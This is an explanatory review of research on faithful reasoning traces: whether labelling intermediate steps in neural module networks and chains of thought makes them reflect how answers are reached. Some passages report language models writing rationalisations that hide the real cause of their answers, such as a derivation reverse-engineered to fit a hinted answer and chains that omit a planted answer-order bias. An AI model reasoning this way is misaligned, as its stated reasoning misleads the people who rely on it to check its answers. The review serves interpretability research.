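# Supervising Intermediate Reasoning Steps: When Labels Make Reasoning Traces Faithful

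## What a faithful reasoning step is, and how it differs from a correct or plausible one

Many AI systems answer a question in stages and show the output of each stage, such as marked regions in a photograph or a few lines of arithmetic. This sequence of intermediate outputs is called a reasoning trace. Developers can train the system on its final answers alone, or they can also label the stages and train on those labels. Labels should make the stages correct more often, but it is harder to say whether they also make the trace an accurate account of how the system reached its answer.

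Take the sentence "All the dogs are black" and a photograph of two dogs, only one of them black. The task is to output True if the sentence fits the picture and False if it does not. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, turn the sentence into a small program:

`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

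The program runs from the inside out. `find[dogs]` picks out every dog, `filter[black]` keeps the black ones, `count` counts each set and `equal` compares the two numbers. Here the counts are two and one, so the correct answer is False. The basic network that Subramanian and colleagues trained does answer False, but its `find` misses one of the dogs. They attribute this to two steps collapsing into one, with `find` doing work that belongs to `filter`. If the rest of the program did plain counting, `find` cannot have taken over all of that work, because passing on only the black dog would have made both counts one and the answer True. The network therefore reached the right answer through a faulty step, which checking only the answers would not have revealed.

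The system in this example is a neural module network, a design that Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* to answer questions about images. A parser turns the question into a program, which determines which small networks, or modules, run and in what order. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?" one module draws a heat map of the red regions and another draws a heat map of the circles. A third module shifts the circle map upwards, a fourth intersects it with the red map, and the last checks whether anything remains. The result that a module passes on is called its module output. In the original version this is a heat map. In the version of Subramanian and colleagues it is a probability for every candidate box in the image, or for every word of a passage when the question is about a text. Andreas and colleagues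 trained all the modules together on questions, images and answers, without telling the "red" module which regions were red. They expected the training objective to make each module specialise, but the example with the dogs gives a reason to doubt that it does.

Language models write their reasoning steps as ordinary text before the answer, called a chain of thought. For example, asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, a model may write that the hypotenuse is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm, add the three sides and answer 30 cm. The model predicts each word from all the text before it, including the question. Unlike a program, it doesn't have to use the result of one step in the next, and it can answer directly from the question whatever the steps contain.

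Outcome supervision trains a model on the final answer alone. Process supervision gives feedback on the individual steps of a language model's solution, so a correct answer reached through a false derivation no longer gets full credit. The counterpart in module networks is auxiliary supervision, which adds a training loss on the module outputs to the loss on the answer.

### Correct, plausible, faithful

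In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized research on explanation for conflating plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, with faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the prediction. They give the example of a classifier with a separate text generator that has learned to write explanations from human-written ones. Its explanations will read well, but nothing in this setup makes them reflect how the classifier reached its decision. They also describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive rationale, and takes the rationale for the model's own reasoning. In that setting, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

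An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because the more plausible highlights accompany the right answers. But the highlights would still misrepresent which words mattered to the system's answer.

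Step correctness, a third property, is agreement between a step and what a competent person would write there. Jacovi and Goldberg do not separate it from plausibility, under which they place human gold labels because such labels express what people think a model *should* do. The distinction is still useful for training, since a step can look convincing and be false. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, recount a case in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a multi-step derivation that ended in 4. Inspection of its internals indicated that it had worked backwards and inserted an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value led to 4. The derivation would have convinced a hurried reader, but a competent reader who checked the steps would have rejected it.

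The literature uses these words loosely, so readers have to check what each "faithfulness" score measures. Subramanian and colleagues call their measure module-wise faithfulness, but it scores how closely module outputs match human annotations, which is step correctness. The grading prompt in *C2-Faith* (2026), a benchmark for language models that judge reasoning, defines a step as unfaithful if it does not follow logically from the steps before it, which is also a test of correctness.

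### Dependence and completeness

A reasoning step is faithful in the narrower sense if the answer depends on what the step states (dependence) and nothing unstated decides the answer (completeness).

Barez and colleagues use a finer list of four criteria. A step is causally relevant if replacing it with its negation would change the answer. The conclusion must causally depend on the reasoning and not on some ulterior factor. The reasoning must be complete, disclosing every critical cause of the answer. It should also be sound, meaning good reasoning by the usual standards. They sensibly hedge on soundness. A model can accurately report bad reasoning, so soundness fits better under correctness.

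Dependence on a step does not guarantee faithfulness, because a model could draw on something other than the step's content, such as a choice of words that carries information no reader would see. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) addresses this by comparing the earlier steps that a model's predictions draw on with the earlier steps that logically support the conclusion, and it counts any dependence beyond that support as unfaithful.

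Completeness is easy to violate, and the design of the original module networks violated it. Andreas and colleagues combined the modules' output with the predictions of a plain recurrent network that read only the question. This was reasonable, because their parser discarded grammatical cues and because "brown" is a good guess for the colour of a bear when the image is poor. But if the answer comes from that guess, the displayed heat maps may have little to do with it.

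No trace can fully satisfy completeness, because a few sentences leave out nearly everything that happens inside a large network. Barez and colleagues therefore only require a trace to include the causes that matter. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness for a given model and task, or even a given kind of input, rather than keep proving that some method is not perfectly faithful.

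For a correct but unused step, the cleanest case comes from Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, who trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 97. A typical chain is

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

(the result is −1, which is 96 modulo 97). Call the prompt e₁ and the intermediate step e₂. Let f₁ be the rule that takes a prompt to its correct step, and f₂ the rule that takes a step to its answer. Wang and colleagues define two extreme ways of producing the answer:

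- Stepwise reasoning: the answer is f₂(e₂), whatever the prompt was.
- Skip-step reasoning: the answer is f₂(f₁(e₁)), whatever the step was.

A skip-step model can still write the correct step "18 − 19" without using it to compute its answer. If someone overwrites the step with "40 − 19", a stepwise model answers 21, while a skip-step model still answers 96.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a wrong step that the model uses. In the question, 30% of an imaginary population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. In its original chain, the model multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%, which was one of the options. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the chain and let the model continue. It wrote that 20% of 30% is 6%. That was not an option, and the model picked 4.67%, the nearest one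 below. The step is false, but the model based its answer on it, so someone who read only the chain would have had a fair idea of how the model reached that answer.

A step can also be both wrong and unused. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, never corrects the error, and then adds the correct length, 13, to the other two sides to get the right perimeter.

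### Comparing steps and intervening on them

The obvious way to test a step is to compare it with what a person would have put there. Subramanian and colleagues had experts draw the correct boxes for each module and scored the overlap. For written solutions, a person or another model can mark each line. When a system gets a question wrong, these comparisons show which module or line went wrong first, and the annotations can also serve as training labels.

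Comparison tests cannot detect an unused step. In the modular arithmetic, a correct step means that e₂ = f₁(e₁), so f₂(e₂) and f₂(f₁(e₁)) are the same number. A stepwise model and a skip-step model with the same correct steps will therefore write identical chains, and neither better annotators nor more annotations can tell them apart. Wang and colleagues note that a model trained only on consistent chains can reach zero loss by either route, or by a mixture of the two. The labels do not favour either route, so if training ends in stepwise reasoning, something else must have led to it.

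Jacovi and Goldberg go further, rejecting any use of human judgement or gold labels in faithfulness evaluation, partly because an explanation should work for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. They also argue that nobody can supply labels for faithfulness, since anyone who knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. This seems right for chains of thought but a little too strong for module networks, where the program itself is part of the explanation. A module named `find[dogs]` that overlooks a dog does not do what its name suggests. A comparison test exposes that mismatch but does not show whether the later `count` module used the boxes at all.

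Intervention tests directly examine whether a model uses a reasoning step. The researcher changes something and sees how this affects the answer. For chains of thought, this approach dates to two 2023 papers.

In one experiment, Turpin and colleagues reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt's worked examples so that the correct option always had the same letter, and then asked a new question. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy dropped by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, while the chains of thought gave reasons for the chosen option without mentioning the ordering. The design tests completeness, because the researchers planted a factor that changed the answer and can check whether the trace mentions it.

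Later versions plant an outright hint, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. Anthropic compares this to slipping a student a note before an exam and then checking whether the student's written reasoning mentions it. In the procedure Zaman and Srivastava (2025) describe in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, the researcher first records the model's answer without a hint, then hints at one of the other options, chosen at random. The test counts only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option. For those, a second model reads the chain of thought and judges whether it mentions the hint.

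Lanham and colleagues left the prompt alone and edited the chain. They took a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight multiple-choice tests, sampled 100 chains for every question, and made four kinds of change:

- Early answering cuts the chain off after each sentence in turn and asks for the answer. If the answer stops changing early on, the remaining sentences came after the conclusion was already fixed.
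- Adding mistakes puts an error into one sentence, as in the television example, and lets the model continue.
- Paraphrasing rewords the chain, to find out whether its particular phrasing carries hidden information.
- Filler tokens replace the chain with rows of dots, to find out whether the extra computing time alone explains the benefit.

Early answering and added mistakes test whether a model's final answer depends on its written steps. In these experiments, that dependence varied widely with the task. The written steps changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. The same model's answers can thus depend heavily on its written steps for one kind of question and very little for another.

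These tests have limits. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not independently observe the model's internal reasoning, and they present each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure, not as proof of faithfulness. Deletion is especially hard to interpret. Networks often have several routes to the same result, and Barez and colleagues point out that when one is blocked, another can take over. An unchanged answer therefore shows that the model can do without the step, but not that it didn't use the step the first time. Inserting an error is more informative because the written and hidden routes then lead to different answers. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) draws the same distinction between whether a model needs its chain and whether a wrong chain constrains what comes next. An edited chain may also be unlike anything the model would write, and that alone could change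 the answer.

The hint test is the most disputed. Zaman and Srivastava object that a chain can omit the hint and still be part of how the hint worked, and they find in their causal analysis that hints act partly through chains that never mention them. Such a chain satisfies dependence but fails completeness. They would call it incomplete rather than unfaithful, whereas Barez and colleagues count completeness as part of faithfulness, so the disagreement is partly about how to define faithfulness. But it is only partly about that, because Zaman and Srivastava also worry that developers who train on the test might well get models that mention hints. Barez and colleagues concede that a high rate of mentions would not show that the other steps in the chain had any effect on the answer.

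## Training neural modules against labelled outputs

A module's output is easier to label than a sentence because it is a list of probabilities. Its label can be a list of the same length, with a 1 for each item the module should select and a 0 for every other item. The auxiliary loss measures the mismatch between the two lists.

The gradient of the answer loss passes back through every later module before it reaches `find`, and any of those modules may learn to compensate for errors in `find` instead of `find` being corrected. The auxiliary loss applies directly to `find` and covers each box separately, but it doesn't measure what the later modules do with the output.

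### Labelling regions in photographs

Subramanian and colleagues tested this on NLVR2, a dataset that pairs a sentence with two photographs and asks whether the sentence is true of them. NLVR2 came without region labels for its intermediate steps, so they borrowed labels from elsewhere and used them only for pre-training. Their source was GQA, a large collection of questions about real photographs in which every question comes with a program. They kept the "exist" questions that need only `find` and `filter`, such as "Are there any red cars?", and trained on them as follows:

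1. An object detector proposes a set of boxes in the photograph.
2. Visual Genome, a dataset of photographs in which people have drawn boxes around the objects, supplies the boxes that `find[cars]` and `filter[red]` should return.
3. For each proposed box, the researchers divide the area it shares with a correct box by the area the two cover together. A ratio above 0.75 makes the proposed box a positive example, and a ratio below 0.25 makes it a negative one. Boxes in between get no label.
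4. Each labelled box adds a binary cross-entropy term to the answer loss. The term is −log p for a positive box and −log(1 − p) for a negative one, where p is the probability that the module gives the box.

If `filter[red]` gives a red car a probability of 0.9, its loss term is about 0.1. If the probability is 0.1, the term is 2.3. In a picture with three red cars, a network that finds only one of them already answers "yes" correctly, so the answer loss is small. The loss on the region labels still penalises the network for the two cars it missed.

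During training on NLVR2, only the answers provide feedback, so the modules can drift from what they learned on GQA. The network receives the correct program for every sentence, so a bad parse cannot explain a bad module output. Two other modules, `with-relation` and `relocate`, never receive labels. `with-relation` keeps the objects that stand in some relation to others, and `relocate` moves from one object to another, such as from a dog to its tongue.

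### Labelling numbers in a passage

For text, the labels come from *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text* (Gupta, Lin and colleagues, 2019). The researchers built modules for DROP, a dataset whose questions about passages call for counting, sorting and arithmetic. They used only the questions that their modules could in principle answer, about a quarter of the dataset.

One example is the question "How many yards was the shortest goal?" To answer it, `find` should pick out every goal in the passage, `find-num` should look up their lengths, and `find-min-num` should select the smallest. But the correct answer contains only the length of the shortest goal, so a network whose early modules pick out only that goal is still scored as correct, even though `find-min-num` has just one length to choose from.

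Gupta and colleagues wrote simple rules to label the missing values. For a question about the longest or shortest touchdown or field goal, the rule finds every mention of that kind of score in the passage and assumes that the nearest number is its length. One of their passages reports field goals of 31, 38 and 39 yards, along with several touchdowns. For a question about the longest field goal, the rule would give a target with one position for each number in the passage, a 1 at 31, 38 and 39, and a 0 everywhere else. This is called a multi-hot vector, because several positions are switched on. If N\* is the target and N the distribution that `find-num` puts out, the loss is

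−Σₖ N\*ₖ log Nₖ

The values in N must sum to one, so the loss is lowest when the three field goals share the probability equally. The loss grows without limit as N concentrates on 39 alone, even though 39 is the right answer. The label therefore penalises this shortcut, which the answer loss does not.

Similar rules cover questions about which of two events came first and which of two groups is smaller. For the event questions, the nearest dates become the targets for `find-date`. Together, the rules label 1,000 of the 20,000 training questions, or 5%. The labels are noisy because the nearest number is sometimes the wrong one, but they take almost no effort to produce.

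Gupta and colleagues also use an auxiliary loss that needs no labels. In early experiments, `find-num`, `find-date` and `relocate` often pointed to words far away from the event in question. A writer usually puts the length of a field goal close to the words "field goal", so they built that habit into the training. Let Aᵢⱼ be the probability with which word i of the passage points to number j. The loss for `find-num` is

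−Σᵢ log( Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ ), where j runs over the numbers within ten words of word i

The inner sum is the probability that word i gives to nearby numbers. The loss rises as this sum shrinks, but it doesn't depend on how the probability is divided within the window. The module therefore learns roughly where to look but not which number is correct.

This rough hint improved answer accuracy far more than the labels did. DROP scores answers by F1, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. With a small recurrent network reading the text, removing the window loss cut the score from 73.1 to 57.3. With BERT, a pretrained language model, training failed to converge without it. Removing the output labels only lowered the score from 77.4 to 76.3 with BERT and from 73.1 to 71.8 with the recurrent network. These scores are averages over four runs. A gain of about one point is small,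 though respectable for labels on one question in twenty.

Counting questions remained difficult. The network with BERT scored 55.7 on them, against 61.6 for MTMSN, a competing model without modules. Gupta and colleagues blame weak feedback, because the answer gives the number of things in a set without identifying them. None of their labelling rules covers counting.

They also left out the rest of DROP because training on a question adjusts the modules in whatever program the parser has chosen, even when no program can express the reasoning the question needs. The modules then learn functions other than the ones they are named for, and labels on a few outputs have to counteract this.

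### Scoring the outputs

Gupta and colleagues showed examples of their modules' outputs but didn't score them. Subramanian and colleagues scored module outputs using the same kind of labels on DROP and the region labels on NLVR2.

For NLVR2, experts drew the correct boxes for every `find`, `filter`, `with-relation` and `relocate` step in 536 examples from the development set. A module counts as selecting a box if it gives the box a probability above 0.5, and a selected box matches an annotated one if their overlap ratio is above 0.5. The measures are then:

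- Precision: the share of selected boxes that match an annotated box.
- Recall: the share of annotated boxes that at least one selected box matches.
- F1: the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, or 2PR/(P + R).

Suppose a picture shows two dogs, and `find[dogs]` selects two overlapping boxes on the same dog and one on a sofa. Precision is 2/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.57. The published figures average such scores over the examples. The highest possible score is 0.89 rather than 1, because a module can only choose among the detector's boxes and the detector misses some objects.

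For DROP, the annotations mark the stretches of text, or spans, that each module should pick out in 215 questions. The error of a module output is

−Σ log(probability that the module puts inside the span), summed over the annotated spans

If a module must find two touchdowns and gives each a probability of 0.5, its error is 1.39. If it gives them probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, its error is 3.93. Lower is better, but the error cannot reach zero when two or more separate spans share the probability, so it is most useful for comparing networks on the same questions.

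Both measures closely resemble the training losses. Training on the region labels raises the probability of boxes that overlap a correct box, and F1 measures the same overlap at a looser threshold. The DROP error has the same logarithmic form as the loss on `find-num`. A better score therefore means that the modules learned to produce the labelled outputs and still do so on new examples. This is harder on NLVR2, because the labels came from a different dataset and training then continued without them.

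### What the labels changed

The network with the best module outputs on NLVR2 combines the labels with a simpler counting module and "decontextualised" words, which means each module receives only the words meant for it. Isolating the effect of the labels therefore requires comparing networks that differ only in whether they were trained on them. When both networks used the simpler counting module, pre-training on region labels raised F1 from 0.28 to 0.36 and left accuracy at 69.6%. When both used decontextualised words, it raised F1 from 0.33 to 0.47 and accuracy from 67.3% to 68.7%. LXMERT, the pretrained network on which the modules are built, reached 71.7% accuracy without any modules.

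An F1 of 0.47 is a little over half the ceiling. Much of the shortfall comes from unusual objects. `find[dogs]` averaged 0.71, but rolls of toilet paper got 0.22 and safety pins 0.05. Water and grass are hard for anyone to put a box around. The measure is also strict, since a selected box counts as an error even if its overlap with the correct one is just under 0.5. When Subramanian and colleagues stopped penalising boxes that touched a correct one, the best network's score rose to 0.62.

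With decontextualised words, the labelled module `find` improved most, from 0.38 to 0.52. `filter`, also labelled, rose from 0.30 to 0.41, and `with-relation` gained as much, from 0.36 to 0.47, without any labels of its own. `with-relation` narrows down the list it receives, so it probably benefited from a better list from `find`. `relocate` has to point to a different object, often a tiny one, and without decontextualised words it improved only from 0.19 to 0.21.

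The result for `relocate` depends on the averaging method, and the paper's appendix gives three alternatives. Each cell in this table shows F1 without labels, then with labels.

| Averaging method | All modules | All modules, decontextualised | `relocate` | `relocate`, decontextualised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per example (the main results) | 0.28 → 0.36 | 0.33 → 0.47 | 0.19 → 0.21 | 0.13 → 0.21 |
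| One precision and recall for the whole dataset | 0.21 → 0.30 | 0.24 → 0.38 | 0.04 → 0.09 | 0.04 → 0.11 |
| Per occurrence of a module | 0.43 → 0.47 | 0.45 → 0.55 | 0.41 → 0.41 | 0.33 → 0.43 |
| Per example, near misses not penalised | 0.38 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.62 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.16 → 0.31 |

Labels raise the overall score under every method of calculating it, so that result is solid. Without decontextualised words, the `relocate` score more than doubles from almost nothing under one method and does not change under another. With decontextualised words, it rises under every method, but most of the gain in the per-example and per-occurrence averages only recovers what the score lost through decontextualisation. The paper's significance test for NLVR2 does not isolate the effect of the labels, because it compares the best network with one that also has a different counting module and ordinary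 words.

On DROP the labels had a larger effect. The overall error fell from 11.2 to 6.5, while answer F1 stayed almost the same, at 65.3 without labels and 65.7 with them. The rules label only the outputs of `find-num` and `find-date`, yet most of the other modules improved too:

| Module on DROP | Labelled? | Error without labels | Error with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find-num` and `find-date` | yes | 13.0 | 7.6 |
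| `find` | no | 13.7 | 7.6 |
| `filter` | no | 16.9 | 10.7 |
| `find-min-num` and `find-max-num` | no | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| `relocate` | no | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The structure of the programs suggests why. `find-num` can't list the lengths of all the goals unless `find` passes it every goal, so the loss on `find-num` also trains `find`. `filter` takes its input from `find`, so it at least gets better input. If this is right, a label placed late in a program can correct the steps before it, and developers may not have to label every module.

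Module outputs can also improve without labels. A DROP network trained without labelled outputs or programs reached an error of 6.9 after the removal of a module that could answer directly from the passage, though its answer F1 was only 60.8. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021), a review of module networks and related systems, describes a trade-off between restricting what modules can do, which limits what they can learn, and paying for more annotation. Borrowed region labels and nearest-number rules make annotation considerably cheaper than this trade-off suggests.

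### Questions with new combinations of steps

A module that does its named job should also do it in programs the network has never run. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on DROP by training on questions that involve a maximum or "greater than" and testing on questions that involve a minimum or "less than". They compared networks trained with and without output labels, giving both the correct programs. On the new questions, the network trained with output labels scored 78.3 F1, compared with 32.3 for the network trained without them.

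The sorting steps make this result easier to interpret. In Gupta and colleagues' design, `find-max-num` and `find-min-num` use a fixed formula to compute the largest or smallest value from the output of `find-num`, so neither has to learn how to sort. However, the list they receive can be wrong. A network trained only on "longest" questions may learn to pass on only the longest touchdown. It would then fail on "shortest" questions, because the shortest touchdown would be missing from the list. Labels that require the full list remove this problem.

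Correcting the labelled outputs raised the score by 46 points on questions where a faulty list leads to a wrong answer. It barely affected the score on familiar questions, where a faulty list and a matching sorting step could still produce the right answer. This difference is the best evidence in these experiments that answers depend on the labelled outputs, but it is indirect, because the labels also changed the rest of the network during training.

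The result on NLVR2 was the opposite. Subramanian and colleagues tested generalisation on three splits: training on short programs and testing on longer ones, training on programs with at most one `filter` and testing on those with two or more, and training on programs that don't combine `filter` with `with-relation` and testing on those that do. Networks with better module outputs did not generalise better, and the one with the worst outputs tended to generalise best. However, the three networks had different counting modules and only one was trained with labels, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of labels. It does rule out the general claim that networks with more correct steps generalise better to new questions.

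### From a matching output to a used one

Subramanian and colleagues present their method as an example of the graded evaluation that Jacovi and Goldberg ask for. But both of the method's scores rest on human labels, and Jacovi and Goldberg rule out using these in tests of faithfulness. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes agreement with human-marked highlights as a common measure of plausibility.

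A network may answer more accurately after training with labelled steps without using those steps. Such gains in accuracy have been reported for two other designs, both trained on GQA.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Module Network for Compositional Visual Reasoning*, label every step before the last. During training they run each program on a scene graph, a hand-made list of the objects in a picture with their properties and relations, to get the correct box for each step. Where a step should return several objects, they keep only the first. Accuracy was 58.1% without these labels, 60.4% with a moderate weight on them, and 59.5% with four times that weight.

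Aissa, Ferecatu and Crucianu (2023), in *Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning*, combine output labels with teacher forcing. At each step in training, the next module receives either the previous module's actual output or the correct one, chosen at random, with the correct one chosen less often as training goes on. Under two ways of matching boxes to labels, answer accuracy was 54.8% and 53.6% with teacher forcing alone, 59.8% and 56.3% with output labels alone, and 63.0% and 63.2% with both. Teacher forcing trains later modules to work from correct inputs, which might well make them depend on those inputs. But Aissa and colleagues measured only answer accuracy and looked at plotted examples of the intermediate steps, so they have no evidence on whether it does.

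Accuracy gains can also come from something other than the content of the labels. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examined methods that train an ordinary, non-modular network to be sensitive to the image regions people consider important. The test set has a different mix of answers from the training set, so a network that guesses from the wording of the question does badly. One of the methods, HINT, raised accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2%. Shrestha and colleagues then repeated the training with the importance scores inverted, so that the irrelevant regions counted as important, and got 48.0%. Random scores gave 48.1%. A crude penalty that pushed every answer's score towards zero did just as well without region labels, reaching 48.9% in its best version.

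Their explanation is that all these interventions disrupt training enough to remove the network's learned tendency to guess. Accuracy on the training set fell too, from 84.0% to 73.9% with the human-marked regions. The gains from labelled modules don't necessarily have the same cause, since HINT works on a different kind of network and the test set is designed so that guessing lowers accuracy. But neither Gupta and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report a control run with scrambled labels, and their gains of one or two points are small enough to need one. The 46 points on DROP's new questions would be much harder to explain this way.

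The network of Chen and colleagues has a more basic problem. Each module passes a vector of 512 numbers to the next. A small extra network predicts a box from that vector, and the label applies to this prediction, which the next module never receives. Training therefore ensures that the right object's location can be recovered from the vector, but later modules may use other information in the vector instead. The predicted box agreed with the label 59% of the time, against 2% for random guessing. That is a good result for step correctness, but it would be the same if the later modules ignored the location. In Subramanian and colleagues' networks, by contrast, the next module receives the same probabilities that the experts score.

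Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, make much the same objection. They cite the work of Chen and colleagues as an example of training that produces a plausible path of inference without a clear role in the answer. Their own test runs a network three times on the same question, with all the objects in the picture, with only the relevant ones, and with only the irrelevant ones. An answer passes if it stays the same with only the relevant objects and changes with only the irrelevant ones. Both conditions are necessary, because a network that answers from the question alone would never change its answer and so would meet the first. The test shows whether the answer depends on the right parts of the picture, but not whether that dependence runs through the output of `find`.

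To test whether a model relies on an intermediate output, someone has to change that output. *VBVR-Pro* (2026) does this with models that draw intermediate images as they reason. In one test the researchers delete an intermediate image before the model can use it in the next step, and in another they cover it with strong noise. This interference harmed the final output more than similar interference with the intermediate text did, which suggests that the models were relying on the images. Noise is an imprecise test, though, because it may simply confuse the model.

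A researcher could run a cleaner version of this test on a trained module network by removing one dog from the output of `find[dogs]` and checking whether the count drops by one. Replacing the module's output with the experts' boxes would show whether correcting that step also corrects a wrong answer. Subramanian and colleagues report neither test, but they have published the correct outputs for all 751 of their annotated examples.

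## How information bypasses a labelled module output

A module output can match its label perfectly and still have no influence on the answer, because later modules may get the information they use through another route, called a bypass. A bypass usually exists because the network's designers gave a module more inputs or capacity than its task requires. In leakage, which is harder to spot, the answer does depend on the labelled output, but partly on information in it that the label doesn't cover.

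### Counting modules with and without access to the picture

Subramanian and colleagues tried three designs for the `count` module, which appears in every NLVR2 program in their network because even "there is a red car" becomes a check that the count is at least one. In each design, pᵢ is the probability the module receives for box i, and vᵢ is a list of 768 numbers describing the box's content.

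- Layer-count adds up the descriptions, weighted by their probabilities, and uses two small neural networks to turn the sum Σ pᵢvᵢ into a number.
- Sum-count returns Σ pᵢ and has nothing to learn.
- Graph-count uses the probabilities and the positions of the boxes. It learns, with fewer than 300 parameters, to merge overlapping boxes and ignore unlikely ones.

Suppose `find` gives all 36 boxes in a picture a probability of 0.5. Sum-count then returns 18, whatever the picture shows. Layer-count receives half the sum of the boxes' descriptions, which may still reveal how many black dogs there are. LXMERT produces these descriptions by processing the boxes together with the sentence, so they may even reflect what the sentence is about. Layer-count can therefore do what `find` and `filter` are meant to do.

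With Sum-count, the network can correct a wrong count only by changing the probabilities, so the answer loss directly trains the earlier modules. But Sum-count counts a dog twice if it has two boxes, and it counts twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each as one object. Graph-count can avoid both errors without using the descriptions. None of the networks in this table had region labels.

| Counting module | Answer accuracy | F1 of module outputs | Share of selected boxes that match, whole dataset |
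|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-count | 71.2% | 0.11 | 7% |
| Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.28 | 25% |
| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.28 | 20% |

The most accurate network, Layer-count, has by far the worst module outputs. In one picture, its `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but `count` still returned the correct number, three. Its outputs are worse mainly for `find` and `filter`. `with-relation` scores 0.37 with both Layer-count and Graph-count, and `relocate` scores higher with Layer-count (0.27 against 0.19).

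Subramanian and colleagues don't report a network that combines Layer-count with region labels. Labels would probably improve the output of `find`, but Layer-count would still receive the descriptions along with the probabilities and could keep doing part of `find`'s work.

### Words that carry their context

A program assigns each module its own words as vectors, but a transformer computes each vector from the whole sentence. In the program `filter[red](find[car])`, the vector for "car" may already express "red". `find` can then return only the red cars, so `filter` removes nothing. In another example, `find[llamas]` selected none of the llamas in a picture. Subramanian and colleagues suspect that the vector for "llamas" also carried the word "eating", so the module searched for llamas that were eating and there were none.

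They therefore decontextualise the words by zeroing out every word that the program does not assign to the module before LXMERT computes the module's input. With this change, `find` selected the llamas. Across the dataset, with Graph-count and no region labels, F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.33, while answer accuracy fell from 69.6% to 67.3%. Recall rose from 0.39 to 0.51 and precision fell from 0.37 to 0.29, so the modules found more of the right boxes but also selected more wrong ones. Some of the lost context was probably useful, since "glasses" on its own, for instance, could mean spectacles or tumblers.

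The text modules have even wider access. Gupta and colleagues give every module the vectors for the entire question and passage as global variables. When a question asks for the longest field goal, the vector for "goal" may also encode "longest", and the vector for each field goal in the passage may encode its length. `find` compares question vectors with passage vectors, so it may be able to pick out the longest field goal itself. Labels on `find-num` penalise that result, but the information remains in the vectors. Subramanian and colleagues describe their remedy only for images, so the modules in their labelled DROP network apparently still have access to this information.

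### A module too many and a module too few

Subramanian and colleagues added `extract-answer` for DROP questions that call for reasoning no combination of the other modules can express. It predicts the first and last word of the answer directly from the passage vectors. When the parser chooses this module, there are no intermediate outputs to inspect. The other modules get no training from that question, while the shared text encoder learns to do the reasoning internally.

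The DROP network trained without labels or example programs had an error of 6.9 without `extract-answer` and 9.5 with it. Removing the module lowered the error of `find` from 13.3 to 8.1, but it also lowered answer F1 from 63.5 to 60.8 because the network lost a module that could handle difficult questions. The researchers supplied the correct programs for scoring, so the error of 9.5 reflects only the harm to the other modules. It does not count the questions that the network itself would have sent to `extract-answer`, which would have shown a reader no intermediate steps.

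A missing module can also make another module's output less faithful. Without `find-max-num`, the program for the longest touchdown becomes `find[touchdown]`, and `find` has to select the longest one by itself. In one passage, a network trained without the sorting modules missed a 2-yard touchdown run when it should have listed every run.

The average result for this change is hard to interpret. Subramanian and colleagues call the error of 8.4 without sorting and comparison modules a significant deterioration, but the network with all its modules and no output labels has a higher error, 11.2. They seem to have meant a comparison with the labelled network, at 6.5. In that case the network without sorting modules must have had labels too, which the paper does not state. The paper's table also lists an error for `find-min-num` and `find-max-num`, modules this network supposedly lacks. The overlooked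 touchdown run illustrates the problem, but the averages don't establish how large the problem is.

### Extra information in a probability

Information can also reach the answer through the labelled output itself. The modules pass on probabilities, which can carry more information than a yes or a no. Gupta and colleagues chose probabilities because these preserve uncertainty about each step and let the answer loss train the earlier modules.

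Suppose a picture shows two black dogs and a brown one, and `find[dogs]` gives each black dog a probability of 0.95 and the brown dog 0.60. All three pass the 0.5 threshold, so the output matches the experts' boxes exactly. `filter[black]` then multiplies each probability by a score of its own. If it ignores colour and gives all three dogs a score of 0.8, the black dogs end up at 0.76 and the brown dog at 0.48. Only the black dogs now pass the threshold, so `filter` is also rated perfect, although the distinction between the dogs came from the probabilities `find` produced.

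The label loss is stricter than the threshold. It is 0.05 for each black dog (−log 0.95) and 0.51 for the brown dog (−log 0.60), so it pushes the brown dog's probability up. But the answer loss may push that probability down, and the label loss pushes less as the probability rises. At probabilities of 0.99 and 0.96, the label losses are only 0.01 and 0.04, yet a later module with large enough weights could still distinguish the colours. On NLVR2, the label loss applies only during pre-training.

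Someone reading this output would take 0.60 to mean that the network was unsure whether the brown animal was a dog. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), the harm of leakage is that people can no longer read the value as the probability that the concept is present.

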